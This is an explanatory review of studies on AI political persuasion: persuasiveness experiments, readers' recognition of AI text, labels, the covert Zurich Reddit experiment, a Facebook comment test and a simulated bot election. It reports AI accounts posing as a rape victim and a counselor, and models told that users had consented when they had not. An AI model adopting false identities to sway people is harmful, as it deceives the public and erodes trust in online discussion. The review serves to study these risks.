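Until recently, AI and humans looked about equally persuasive. *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 12 comparisons from seven studies with 17,422 participants. The average difference between AI and human persuaders was 0.02 standard deviations, or about half a point on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. But the results varied far more than chance would explain, and together the studies covered single messages and conversations about both politics and health. The average is therefore a poor guide to how persuasive a particular model would be in a particular setting.

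Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, then compared newer models with skilled human persuaders. In three experiments, British participants chatted about a policy with a human or an AI, without being told which. The human persuaders included winners of a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters helped choose the issues, had eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, in which they practiced against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place.

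| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

No individual persuader reliably did better than the AI. The AI's main advantage was how much it wrote. It replied almost instantly with 294 words on average, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write short messages at human speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

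Most AI-written posts are even shorter than those restricted messages. The covert campaign for President Marcos of the Philippines mostly requested comments of ten words or fewer, which leave little room for evidence. An operator who uses AI to hold real conversations could still benefit a great deal, because an AI no more persuasive than a champion debater costs far less and can talk to thousands of people at once.

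The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had made things up. The human persuaders were at a disadvantage because they could not paste in prepared text, whereas a campaign worker with a good script might.

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect in this group had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 14 percent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. A single conversation with an AI can thus still have a small effect months later, but an operator trying to influence an election would do better to hold such conversations shortly before the vote.

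### From opinions to actions

A campaign may want people to vote, protest or give money, and a measured change in opinion does not guarantee any of these. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament, child poverty and facial recognition. Signing meant entering a name and email address on a separate website. Beforehand, each participant chatted either with an AI that tried to persuade them to sign without revealing that purpose, or with one that discussed a neutral topic. The two experiments had 14,779 participants.

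The persuasive conversations increased the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first, participants also gave 4.9 percentage points more of their bonus payment to the organization behind the petition.

Changes in opinion did not predict changes in behavior. The researchers compared 15 combinations of models and instructions in the first experiment and eight persuasion strategies in the second, and those that changed opinions most did not gain the most signatures. The correlations between opinion change and signatures gained were 0.05 and 0.18, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. In the second experiment, giving facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst for gaining signatures. It still raised signing by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 for the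 best strategy.

With so few conditions to compare, the correlations are imprecise. A standard calculation puts the 95 percent interval for the second correlation at roughly −0.6 to 0.8, so a fairly strong relationship is still possible. The correlations also compare strategies, not people, so they can't rule out that participants who changed their minds were more likely to sign. The poor performance of facts is stronger evidence that persuasion and mobilization work differently.

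Further analysis supports this, since opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it. An influence operation could therefore affect politics by getting sympathizers to act, even if it changed no one's mind. Opinion surveys would miss most of that effect.

In the comparison with experts, professional canvassers and an AI also asked participants to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for years. The canvassers increased donations by 6.6 percent of the bonus and the AI by 21.3 percent. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable. Signatures and small gifts require little of people, so these results are weak evidence about how they would vote.

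### How a feed differs from a survey

Survey participants have agreed to take part and receive money for their attention. Someone scrolling through replies may skip a post after three words. This matters because the effect on a whole population depends on how many people read the message:

Average shift in the population = share who read the message × average shift per reader

Suppose 20,000 of a city's one million voters read a post that moves their opinions by 3 points. The average opinion among all the city's voters then moves by 0.06 points, and if 40 percent of the effect remains after a month, the shift at that point is 0.024 points. Doubling the number of readers would increase the average shift as much as doubling the persuasiveness of the text, and is often easier.

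Most of the messages in the experiments also had no visible author, whereas a real post has a name, a picture and often a stated party. Argyle and colleagues cite research in which political information persuades people mainly when no strong cues reveal the sender's group. The account of a "proud Arizona Republican" may persuade some Republicans and put off everyone else. A label identifying a post as AI-written is another such cue.

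Participants also usually saw only one side of an issue. Comparing them with a control group that read nothing measures the effect of an unanswered argument, but a thread about gun control normally includes arguments from both sides. If rival campaigns used equally persuasive AI, some of their effects would probably cancel out.

The experiments also do not test false consensus, the danger that most concerns Schroeder and colleagues, because each participant read an argument or spoke to one partner. Short posts that give no reasons might change few opinions in a persuasion experiment but still mislead readers about which side is more popular.

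The researchers have responded to some of these objections. One common criticism is that participants report the opinions they think the experimenters want. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that this rarely happens in online surveys, and Hackenburg and colleagues argue that it could hardly explain effects that last for months. Hackenburg and colleagues also note that survey experiments with volunteers usually give results close to those from representative samples.

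Hackenburg and colleagues concede that attention is a critical bottleneck, since the long, fact-filled conversations that persuade best are the hardest to get people to have outside a survey. In the comparison with experts, they add that a message's reach varies much more than its persuasiveness. But they also mention political campaigns that already use AI to exchange text messages with voters. Goldstein and colleagues thought their results might understate the danger because they tested one article, while a propagandist could show people many.

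Experiments on live platforms, including one on Reddit, avoid some of these problems. There is also evidence that ordinary feeds can change opinions when people keep returning to the same source. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US election in which researchers paid young adults to follow progressive video creators and answer quizzes about them. The participants' policy views moved to the left. But the creators were real people with a style and a following, which few of the exposed networks have managed to imitate.

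The dialogue experiments more closely resemble the operation that cloned an Iranian activist's Telegram account to talk with the activist's contacts. But the persuader in the experiments was always a stranger, and Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages within an existing relationship can be unusually effective. An AI that impersonates a friend might therefore be more persuasive than these results suggest, though it reaches only a few dozen people.

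## Experiments on whether readers recognize AI writing and respond to labels

In many of the persuasion experiments, researchers did not tell participants whether a person or an AI had written the message. People reading social media seldom know either. They can discount a post for being AI-written only if they recognize that it is or see a label, and even then they may agree with the argument.

### How researchers measure recognition

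In a typical test, people read a mixture of human and AI texts and guess which is which. Tossing a coin would get 50 percent right. Accuracy depends partly on which way people lean, however. Someone who calls every post human scores 50 percent if half the posts are human but only 25 percent if a quarter are. Some researchers therefore use a measure called sensitivity, or d′, which separates the ability to tell the texts apart from the lean:

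d′ = z(share of AI posts called AI) − z(share of human posts called AI)

Here z converts a share into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, in standard deviations. A reader who calls human-written and AI-written posts "AI" equally often scores zero.

*Modeling Human Responses to Multimodal AI Content* (2025) reports a d′, a measure of how well participants could tell AI-made posts from others, of 0.87 for text-only social media posts and 2.83 for posts with both text and visuals. If half the posts were AI-made and participants had no bias toward either answer, those scores would mean about 67 and 92 percent correct. Participants often recognized an AI-made post because its picture did not match its words, a clue that text-only posts lack.

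### The cues people rely on

*Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023) reports six experiments in which more than 4,600 participants read self-descriptions like those on job, dating and home-sharing sites. Participants could not reliably tell which ones an AI had written. They took first-person pronouns and mentions of family as signs of a human writer, but the AI texts contained these just as often. The paper also showed that an AI could exploit these beliefs to produce text that readers found "more human than human".

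This helps explain why personas are useful to an operator. A fake mother or veteran naturally writes "I" and mentions family, and readers wrongly trust these cues.

Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, found that people were also poor at identifying AI posts in social media discussions. Some AI posts made readers uneasy even though the readers could not identify them correctly. Both studies are now mainly of historical interest because the models have changed so much.

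### Tests with political posts and newer models

Of the experiments on recognizing AI writing, *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) used the posts most like those in exposed campaigns. The researchers collected tweets on 11 divisive topics, including abortion, Brexit and the war in Ukraine, all written before March 2022 so that few if any came from an LLM. They then had GPT-4o write tweets that took the same positions. When 250 people judged whether samples of the tweets were written by a human or by AI, they were right 61.2 percent of the time. Accuracy fell to 53.9 percent when GPT-4o wrote the tweets after extra training on ordinary ones.

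The difference was largely stylistic. Without the extra training, GPT-4o wrote longer tweets than people do and used far more emojis. The training removed most of these differences, so the better result for the standard model reflects its default habits more than any lasting limit on what an LLM can imitate.

In *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025), 203 people saw a real Reddit conversation beside an artificial one of the same length and were asked which was human. They chose correctly 66 percent of the time when GPT-4o wrote the artificial conversation, but only 56 percent when Llama 3, an open-weight model, wrote it. Longer conversations were not significantly easier to judge. People would probably do worse in a feed, because judging one text alone is harder than choosing between two.

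The 58 most successful participants most often mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humor. Others noticed that the AI was too formal or agreed too readily.

*Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* describes a larger test, with 2,340 people in Britain and 13 models released between 2019 and April 2024. Participants read invented news, account profiles, tweets and replies about a member of parliament's alleged misuse of funds or a false change of voting date. For nine of the models, participants judged the AI text to be human more than half the time on average. They could still have been better than chance at telling the two apart if, for example, they judged 55 percent of AI texts but 75 percent of human texts to be human.

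Tests with newer models have moved away from short political posts. *Can Humans Tell?* (2026) used news fragments written by six LLMs and found that readers could not distinguish any of the models' text from human writing. Readers who said they knew more about fake news did somewhat better, but those with more extreme politics did not differ significantly from the rest.

Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026), in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Gemma 3 revise six real LinkedIn posts. The 214 participants were right 49 percent of the time about whether an AI had altered a post. Part of this low score arose because participants assumed a human author when unsure, while three of the four posts each person saw were AI-altered. Since each post began as a human draft, the experiment is most relevant to people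 who use a chatbot to polish their own writing.

These results suggest that ordinary readers' accuracy on short political posts is somewhere between chance and the low 60s in percent, although the direct evidence comes from 2024 models. Practice may help. Liam Dugan, a researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, says in WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* that people who often use AI can be fairly accurate. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of 30 studies, cites one in which accuracy reached about 85 percent, but its participants judged conversations and knew in advance that their partner might be a chatbot. Few people scrolling through replies would have that possibility in mind.

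### Whether a label weakens the argument

*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2025) tested labels on 1,601 Americans in July 2024. Each participant read a GPT-4o message supporting one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. One group saw a label that attributed the message to an expert AI model, another saw one that attributed it to a human policy expert, and a third saw no label.

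The messages raised support by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label changed this effect by 0.11 points compared with no label (95 percent interval −1.73 to 1.96) and reduced it by 1.04 points compared with the human label. Neither difference was statistically significant. Labels also did not significantly change how accurate participants found the message or whether they would share it. Nearly 95 percent of the AI-label group believed the label, so disbelief cannot explain the result.

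The experiment used policies on which few people had firm views, to give a label effect the best chance of showing. It described the AI as an "expert", which may have made the label more flattering than one a platform would use. Older participants responded about 3 points less favorably to the AI label than to the human one.

*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025) tested a plainer label on a random sample of 3,861 British adults. Everyone read an article about universal basic income, designed to look like a BBC page. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale, about 4 percent of the scale's range, and slightly reduced interest in the policy. It did not significantly change support for the policy.

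The finding on support is weaker evidence than the finding from Gallegos and colleagues. Every participant read the article, so the experiment cannot show whether the article persuaded anyone. If the article persuaded no one, a label had no persuasive effect to reduce.

### The penalty for using AI

People may accept an argument and still think less of whoever used AI to deliver it. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) measured this with 1,800 people in the United States and 1,800 in Britain. Participants named an issue they cared about, then read a description of a campaign that disagreed with them and wanted to talk. The descriptions varied in whether the campaign wanted to inform or persuade them, and whether a person or an AI chatbot would talk to them.

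The figures are average differences on seven-point scales, and an asterisk marks those too small to distinguish from zero.

| Judgment | Persuading instead of informing (US / UK) | AI instead of a person (US / UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* / −0.23 | 0.02* / −0.03* |
| Threat to one's freedom of opinion | 0.87 / 0.79 | 0.19 / 0.27 |
| Acceptability of the outreach | −0.50 / −0.57 | −0.58 / −0.55 |
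| Positive impact | −0.30 / −0.31 | −0.44 / −0.31 |
| Intention to avoid future campaign contact | 0.42 / 0.56 | 0.38 / 0.50 |
| Negative view of the organization | 0.38 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.48 |

Persuasive intent mainly made people feel that their freedom to hold their own opinion was under threat. AI use did more damage to the organization's reputation. The two negative effects did not reinforce each other, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch had expected the combination to be especially unpopular. In Britain the effects partly overlapped, so AI use made less difference when a campaign was openly persuasive.

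Participants only imagined the outreach, so the study measures their opinions of the practice, not their reactions to actual messages. It also concerns a campaign that identifies itself, whereas a covert operator has no public reputation to lose until someone exposes the network.

### Disclosing the purpose

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy. Their opinions moved by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale when the chatbot had no label, and by 13.1 points when it had a prominent "AI-generated" label. Opinions moved by only 6.3 points in a third group, which saw the label together with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal.

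The plain label gave participants almost no new information, since at least 98 percent of those who saw no label also knew they were talking to an AI. Learning the purpose made people argue back more and see the conversation as more manipulative. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports that a general warning before such a conversation also helped protect people against persuasion.

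Rauchfleisch and Jungherr caution that their results may not apply to feeds, where readers often don't know who wrote a post. A covert influence operation also wouldn't disclose its purpose, which was the information that worked in their study, so someone else would have to discover it and tell readers.

### Why the results differ

Label studies seem to conflict largely because they measure different outcomes. Knowing that AI was used fairly consistently lowers readers' trust in the sender. It sometimes makes them rate the message as less accurate, usually by a little. In experiments that measured opinions before and after a message, it hardly changed how much readers agreed with the message.

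*Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes a study in which people trusted news articles less when a label said AI had generated them, even though they rated the articles accurate and fair. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) cites an experiment in which people rated arguments less persuasive if they thought an AI had written them. But readers may be poor judges of what has changed their minds, so these ratings may not reflect how much the arguments persuaded them. Gallegos and colleagues suggest that arguments built on facts and logic may be especially likely to stay persuasive when labeled as AI-written, because readers can find the reasons credible regardless of who wrote them.

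Outside politics, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly found that warnings that a chatbot tended to flatter its users made people trust it slightly less but had limited effect on whether its advice swayed them.

Labels might matter more for astroturfing than for reasoned arguments. Even if an AI label would not make an argument less persuasive, it could stop readers from counting a fake persona, such as a nurse, as a member of the public. None of these experiments tested whether readers who see labels on several personas revise their view of what the public thinks.

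### Posts without a label

Platforms cannot label every AI-written post, and operators have good reason to leave theirs unlabeled. Suppose 30 of 100 posts are AI-written and 20 of those are labeled. Of the 80 unlabeled posts, 10, or 12.5 percent, are AI-written. A reader who knew these numbers would reasonably become more confident that an unlabeled post was written by a person, even though those 10 may include the posts most designed to deceive.

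Experiments have found that when only some items carry a credibility warning, people judge the others more credible, according to the research summary in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026). This "implied truth effect" persists even after researchers explain the labeling policy. The warnings concerned disputed content, however, and readers may not treat an "AI-generated" label as a similar reason to doubt a post.

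People who disclose their use of AI may also lose readers' trust in feeds that mix human and AI writing. The same summary describes a 2019 experiment in which Jakesch and colleagues showed participants human-written Airbnb profiles. Calling a profile AI-written lowered trust in its host only when participants thought they were seeing a mixture of human and AI profiles. The researchers called this the Replicant Effect. However, Joos and colleagues cite a larger 2024 experiment in which AI labels had no significant effect on credibility.

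In the experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, 39 percent of people who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31 percent thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Widespread labeling would probably lead more readers to assume that unlabeled political posts were written by humans, but how many more is unknown. The small difference in persuasion between the human and AI labels suggests that this would increase an operator's credibility more than the persuasiveness of the argument.

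### Real people accused of being bots

Readers who try to spot AI posts themselves will often mistake human-written posts for AI. Suppose a reader correctly judges 61 percent of both human and AI posts, and 50 of the 1,000 posts in a feed are AI-written. The reader would correctly flag about 31 posts and wrongly flag about 371, so only about one in 13 flagged posts would be AI-written. Most people lean toward assuming a human author, so they would flag fewer posts but also miss more of the AI-written ones.

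Accusations that someone is a bot often have little to do with detection. Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) carried out the first large study of bot accusations on Twitter, *You are a Bot!*, and found that users mostly called someone a bot to deny the person's humanity. They warned researchers not to treat such accusations as evidence of automation.

The same problem has arisen with LLMs. *That's AI Slop, You Bot!* (2026) analyzed 25 million comments on Reddit and the technology forum Hacker News from 2023 to 2026. The share of AI accusations that used an insulting label rose more than tenfold, and "slop" came to account for 94 percent of the insults. Older terms for inauthentic posts, such as "shill" and "astroturf", showed no such rise. The study also compared human-written comments that drew an accusation with similar ones that did not, and found that the features that statistically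 separate AI from human prose did not predict who would be accused.

Jenny Campbell, a deaf Reddit user whom WHYY interviewed, had to defend herself against accusations of using AI roughly a dozen times in five months. The first came after she wrote a careful reply to someone asking about mental health. Writing was her main way to express herself as a child, and she thinks people accuse her because she writes well. She has since stopped using em dashes and now puts mistakes in her comments on purpose.

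## Tests on live platforms and in simulated elections

Two teams studied people outside paid surveys. One posted AI-written replies to Reddit users who did not know about the experiment, and the other controlled which comments Facebook users saw under a post. A third team released students' bots into a simulated electorate made up of LLMs.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich posted AI-written replies on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to argue against it. If a reply makes them reconsider, they award its writer a "delta".

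The researchers, who have stayed anonymous, described their method in an extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?*. They excluded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, because the models lacked it. They then randomly assigned each remaining post to one type of reply:

- Generic: LLMs saw only the title and text of the post.
- Personalized: the LLMs also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another LLM had guessed from the poster's last 100 posts and comments.
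- Community-aligned: a version of GPT-4o wrote the reply after extra training on comments that had earned deltas.

For each post, the software generated 16 draft replies, and an LLM judge picked the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher checked the replies for harmful content, and the accounts posted them after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

| Type of reply | Earned a delta (percent) | 95 percent interval |
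|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18.0 | 13 to 25 |
| Generic | 16.8 | 12 to 23 |
| Community-aligned | 9.0 | 5 to 14 |
| Human replies | 2.7 | 2 to 3 |

The AI replies earned deltas at roughly three to six times the human rate. Generic replies did better than about 96 percent of the forum's experts, defined as active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas. The gap between personalized and generic replies could easily be due to chance, which fits the survey evidence that tailoring adds little. According to the researchers, nobody on the forum suggested an AI had written the replies.

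### Weighing the Reddit results

Random assignment makes the types of AI reply comparable with each other, but not with human replies. The human figure covers everyone who replied directly to a post, including those who wrote one hasty sentence. Each AI reply was chosen from 16 drafts, and a person who posted only the best of 16 attempts would presumably also do better than average. The comparison with experts partly answers this objection. The researchers also counted a human reply as successful if it led to a delta anywhere in the discussion below it, which favors the humans, and the results held after they accounted for how quickly replies appeared.

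A bigger problem is that the researchers dropped every post that somebody later deleted, leaving 478 of the 1,061 posts the accounts had commented on. Because the deletions came after the replies, they may have depended on how the discussion went. For example, annoyed posters might have been more likely to delete their posts than persuaded ones.

If the three groups were about equal in size, their success rates imply around 70 deltas. Assuming none of the other 583 posts earned one, the AI's success rate has a rough lower bound of 6.6 percent, which is still more than twice the human rate if deletions did not affect the human rate. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a total of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or 7.7 percent. The AI probably did still outperform humans, but its success rate may be closer to three times theirs than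 six.

Many of the AI's comments also claimed a false identity. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) used an LLM to classify 1,532 of the comments, which the forum's moderators had released. About 43 percent claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience, and 75 percent cited an outside source, such as a law or a study. The released data do not show which comments were generic, personalized or community-aligned, or which model wrote them, so they cannot show how much the false identities contributed to each group's success. A reply from an apparent survivor of sexual assault may persuade people because of the claimed experience, and a person making the same false claim might have been just as persuasive.

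The forum is unusual because its users ask for counterarguments and are expected to acknowledge good ones. A delta may mark a small concession, and it doesn't show how far the poster's opinion moved or whether the change lasted. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* also criticizes the lack of controls for bots and trolls, who may have been among the posters.

Human review makes the experiment less like a mass campaign, because an operator posting thousands of replies a day would have to pay for similar checks or accept more embarrassing mistakes. The review probably did little to raise the success rate, since the reviewer looked for harm, not persuasiveness.

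After the backlash, the researchers decided not to publish a full paper. They permanently stopped using the data, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*. Outsiders therefore cannot examine the deleted posts or compare them with a different human baseline. The abstract is good evidence that AI replies can succeed in a real discussion, but weak evidence of how much they outperform people. Its claim that the AI surpassed all known benchmarks of human persuasiveness goes well beyond what a count of deltas can support.

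### The ethical dispute

The researchers contacted the forum's moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told users about it on April 26. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI comments, and none of the users had agreed to take part.

The accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counselor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, was concerned that the forum, which depends on members trusting that they are talking to people, might lose that trust.

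Other objections concerned the researchers' conduct. The Decoder reports that they falsely told the models that users had given informed consent. According to Pursuit, the university's ethics board had approved arguments based on values, but the researchers added personalization without seeking new approval. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level", as quoted in Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users*. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands.

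The researchers apologized for breaking the rules but argued that disclosing the use of AI would have made the experiment impossible, that users of this forum ask for opposing arguments, and that the subject was important enough to justify the violation. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning. It also called the risks minimal and said that suppressing publication would be disproportionate to the value of the findings. Retraction Watch later reported that the researchers had not followed recommendations from the ethics committee, and that the university would introduce stricter reviews.

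The argument about disclosure is a reasonable explanation for not labeling each reply, but not for leaving out the moderators, who say they are happy to help researchers who approach them first. The experiment did not need invented trauma either. Telling the models not to claim personal experiences would have removed one of the worst deceptions and given a cleaner test of the models' arguments.

Less deceptive methods exist, but they measure somewhat different things. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions. This approach involves no unwitting participants, but it cannot show how a live discussion would develop. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes a small test on YouTube with an account whose profile said it was an AI agent. Some of its comments drew likes and debate, others got no response, and one user replied "CHATGPT" with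 laughing emojis. The test had no control group, so it does not show whether the comments changed anyone's mind.

### What visible comments do on Facebook

In *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, Donati and Song (2026) ran a larger field experiment without AI-written comments. They worked with Color of Change, a US racial justice organization, and paid Facebook to show posts supporting the group's causes.

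A first campaign reached about 135,000 people and collected about 1,500 direct comments. In conservative areas, comments equaled 1.3 percent of the people reached, and supportive comments only 0.3 percent. Supportive reactions, such as likes and hearts, equaled about 7 percent. The comments therefore made the audience look much more hostile than the reactions did.

In March and April 2025, Donati and Song showed a post about environmental justice to about a million other users. They randomized whether people could see no comments, two supportive ones, two opposing ones, or one of each. All the visible comments came from the first campaign, and software hid new ones as soon as users posted them.

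On Facebook, people had to click to read the comments on these posts. Comments raised the share of users who opened the post from about 0.25 to 0.30 percent, whichever side the comments took. Opposing comments also increased interactions (reactions, comments and shares) by 43 percent and link clicks by 15 percent, while supportive comments had no significant effect on either measure. Few people had responded to begin with, so these increases amount to only about 24 extra interactions and 90 extra clicks among the roughly 265,000 people in the opposing group. Most of the extra interactions supported the organization.

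Clicks are a poor measure of attitudes, so the researchers also surveyed 3,868 Americans, who each saw three posts. Opposing comments moved attitudes away from the organization's position by 0.12 standard deviations. They also reduced the share of participants who pledged part of any lottery winnings to the organization by 5.3 percentage points, from 73 percent. Supportive comments had no significant effect on attitudes or donations.

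Opposing comments also lowered Democrats' estimates of how many other participants held progressive views. The drop was smaller and not statistically significant among Republicans, and absent among independents. The result for Democrats is some of the most direct evidence for the false-consensus argument, because a few comments changed what people thought others believed. However, donations fell among both Democrats and Republicans, so changed beliefs about other people cannot fully explain the fall in donations.

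Most of the comments expressed disagreement without giving reasons, much like the short posts in exposed campaigns. An AI-written comment might have the same effect if readers took it for a real person's opinion, but the experiment did not test this. The experiment also covered only one organization and one issue. Because all the posts were progressive, Donati and Song could not separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of conservative comments.

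### Capture the Narrative

*On Capturing the Narrative* (Vassar, Masood and Pearce, 2026) describes a four-week competition in which 108 teams from 18 Australian universities tried to influence a fictional presidential election. The electorate consisted of 4,000 simulated citizens, each run by an LLM and given a profile with 40 characteristics, such as age, job and political leaning. The organizers assigned each team to support either Victor Hawthorne, on the left, or Marina Castillo, on the right. Each team could run up to 40 bots on an invented social network called Legit Social. The bots could not vote, but they produced 7,068,206 posts, about 60 percent of the network's content.

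Hawthorne narrowly won the simulated election. When the organizers reran it without the teams' posts, Castillo won with a swing of 1.78 percent, according to Open Forum's *Capturing the narrative*. If "swing" means the change in a candidate's vote share, this equals about 71 of the 4,000 citizens. In UNSW's *Training the next generation to spot AI misinformation* (2025), Pearce says the bots affected the simulated world "just as real-world bot campaigns impact the real-world too".

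The rerun is not evidence for that comparison. A rule written by the designers decided, partly by chance, whether a citizen's opinions changed after each interaction, so the result depends on how persuadable the designers made the citizens. Chance may also explain some of the swing, since two elections without bots could differ by several dozen votes. The organizers would need to rerun each version many times to measure how much results vary by chance. Bots also campaigned for both candidates, so their effects may have partly canceled out.

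The competition is more informative about the student operators, who were real people. About half of those surveyed afterward agreed that building a bot for the platform was easy, though most had technical backgrounds. The scoring rewarded engagement, and seven students said they gave up on subtle influence and turned to spam. Mackey-Laws (2025) reports in *Inside the cyber competition that trains students to detect* that one team pushed posts to the top of the trending page by having one bot post and 39 other bots like the post within minutes. A real platform might discount likes from such accounts.

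High engagement did not necessarily help a team's candidate win. The organizers chose four finalists by engagement points, and only one had supported Hawthorne, according to UNSW's *Queensland team wins Capture the Narrative event* (2025).

The competition was also meant to help students recognize manipulation. Vassar and colleagues found in surveys that students did not become more confident at spotting bots and reported less guilt about spreading misinformation than before. Only 83 students answered the second survey, down from 256 for the first, and the game had no real victims.

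Simulated users may be most useful for deciding what to test on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms*, Li, Wertz and colleagues (2026) used 13,835 LLM agents to compare ways a platform could promote better content. They recommend such simulations for early evaluation, before more expensive experiments with human participants.

### Why strong effects and weak campaigns are compatible

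Experiments find that AI-written messages can change opinions, yet most exposed campaigns seem to have achieved little. Limited reach can explain the difference.

Suppose a campaign reaches 30,000 real readers in a country with 5 million voters. It moves each reader's opinion by an average of 2 points on a 100-point scale, and half of that effect lasts. Scientific American reports a similar effect from an experiment in which a chatbot argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump and moved Americans' preferences by a couple of points. The lasting change in average opinion among all voters is:

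(readers ÷ voters) × shift per reader × share that lasts = (30,000 ÷ 5,000,000) × 2 × 0.5 = 0.006 points

The result changes in proportion to the number of readers:

| Real readers | Share of voters | Lasting change in average opinion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.06% | 0.0006 |
| 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| 300,000 | 6% | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 20% | 0.2 |
| 5,000,000 | 100% | 1 |

Even 30,000 readers may be hard to get. In the Facebook experiment, only about 0.3 percent of users opened a post that had comments. At that rate, an operator would need to show a post to 10 million people for 30,000 to open it. Replies on X are easier to see, so the share of users who read them may be much higher.

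No ordinary poll could detect a change of 0.006 points. If opinions have a standard deviation of 30 points, comparing two random samples with a margin of error that small would take about 190 million people in each, far more than the country's electorate. The lack of a visible change in the polls suggests that any effect on average opinion was small, but it does not show that the campaign's readers were unaffected.

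The calculation averages the effect over the whole country, but an operator may target one place. If all 30,000 readers lived in a district with 100,000 voters, the same effect would move average opinion there by 0.3 points, 50 times the national figure. Reaching undecided voters could also matter more than reaching committed supporters.

It also treats the campaign as a single exposure. A persona that people see every week could renew an effect before it fades, or readers could tire of the argument and ignore it. Most experiments expose readers only once, so they cannot show which is more likely.

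A small average change could still decide a close contest. If 300 of the 30,000 readers switched from one candidate to the other, the gap would change by 600 votes, which could reverse a result decided by 500. But we cannot work out from a 2-point shift in opinion how many people would switch.

Finally, the estimate leaves out false consensus. If a legislator drops a bill because the replies to it look hostile, a campaign may have changed policy without changing any voter's opinion.

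## Detecting AI-written text in short posts

A text detector is software that scores how likely it is that an AI wrote a text. The user picks a threshold, and the detector flags every text that scores above it. A higher threshold flags fewer human-written texts but misses more AI-written ones, so evaluating a detector requires both its detection rate (the share of AI-written texts it flags) and its false positive rate (the share of human-written texts it flags), rather than a single accuracy figure.

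Detectors work well on long texts from familiar models. Political posts are short, and the operator may have used any model.

### How the detectors work

**Trained classifiers** learn from texts that developers know were written by people or by an LLM. Developers feed these examples to a small language model, such as RoBERTa, and training adjusts the model until it gives AI texts high scores and human texts low ones. The commercial detector Pangram is a trained classifier, according to the research group Epoch AI. A classifier can learn any regular difference between the two sets of examples, including irrelevant ones. If all the human examples come from one newspaper, it may learn that newspaper's style.

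**Perplexity** measures how surprising a text is to a language model. It uses the same next-token probabilities that an LLM uses to write. For a text of n tokens:

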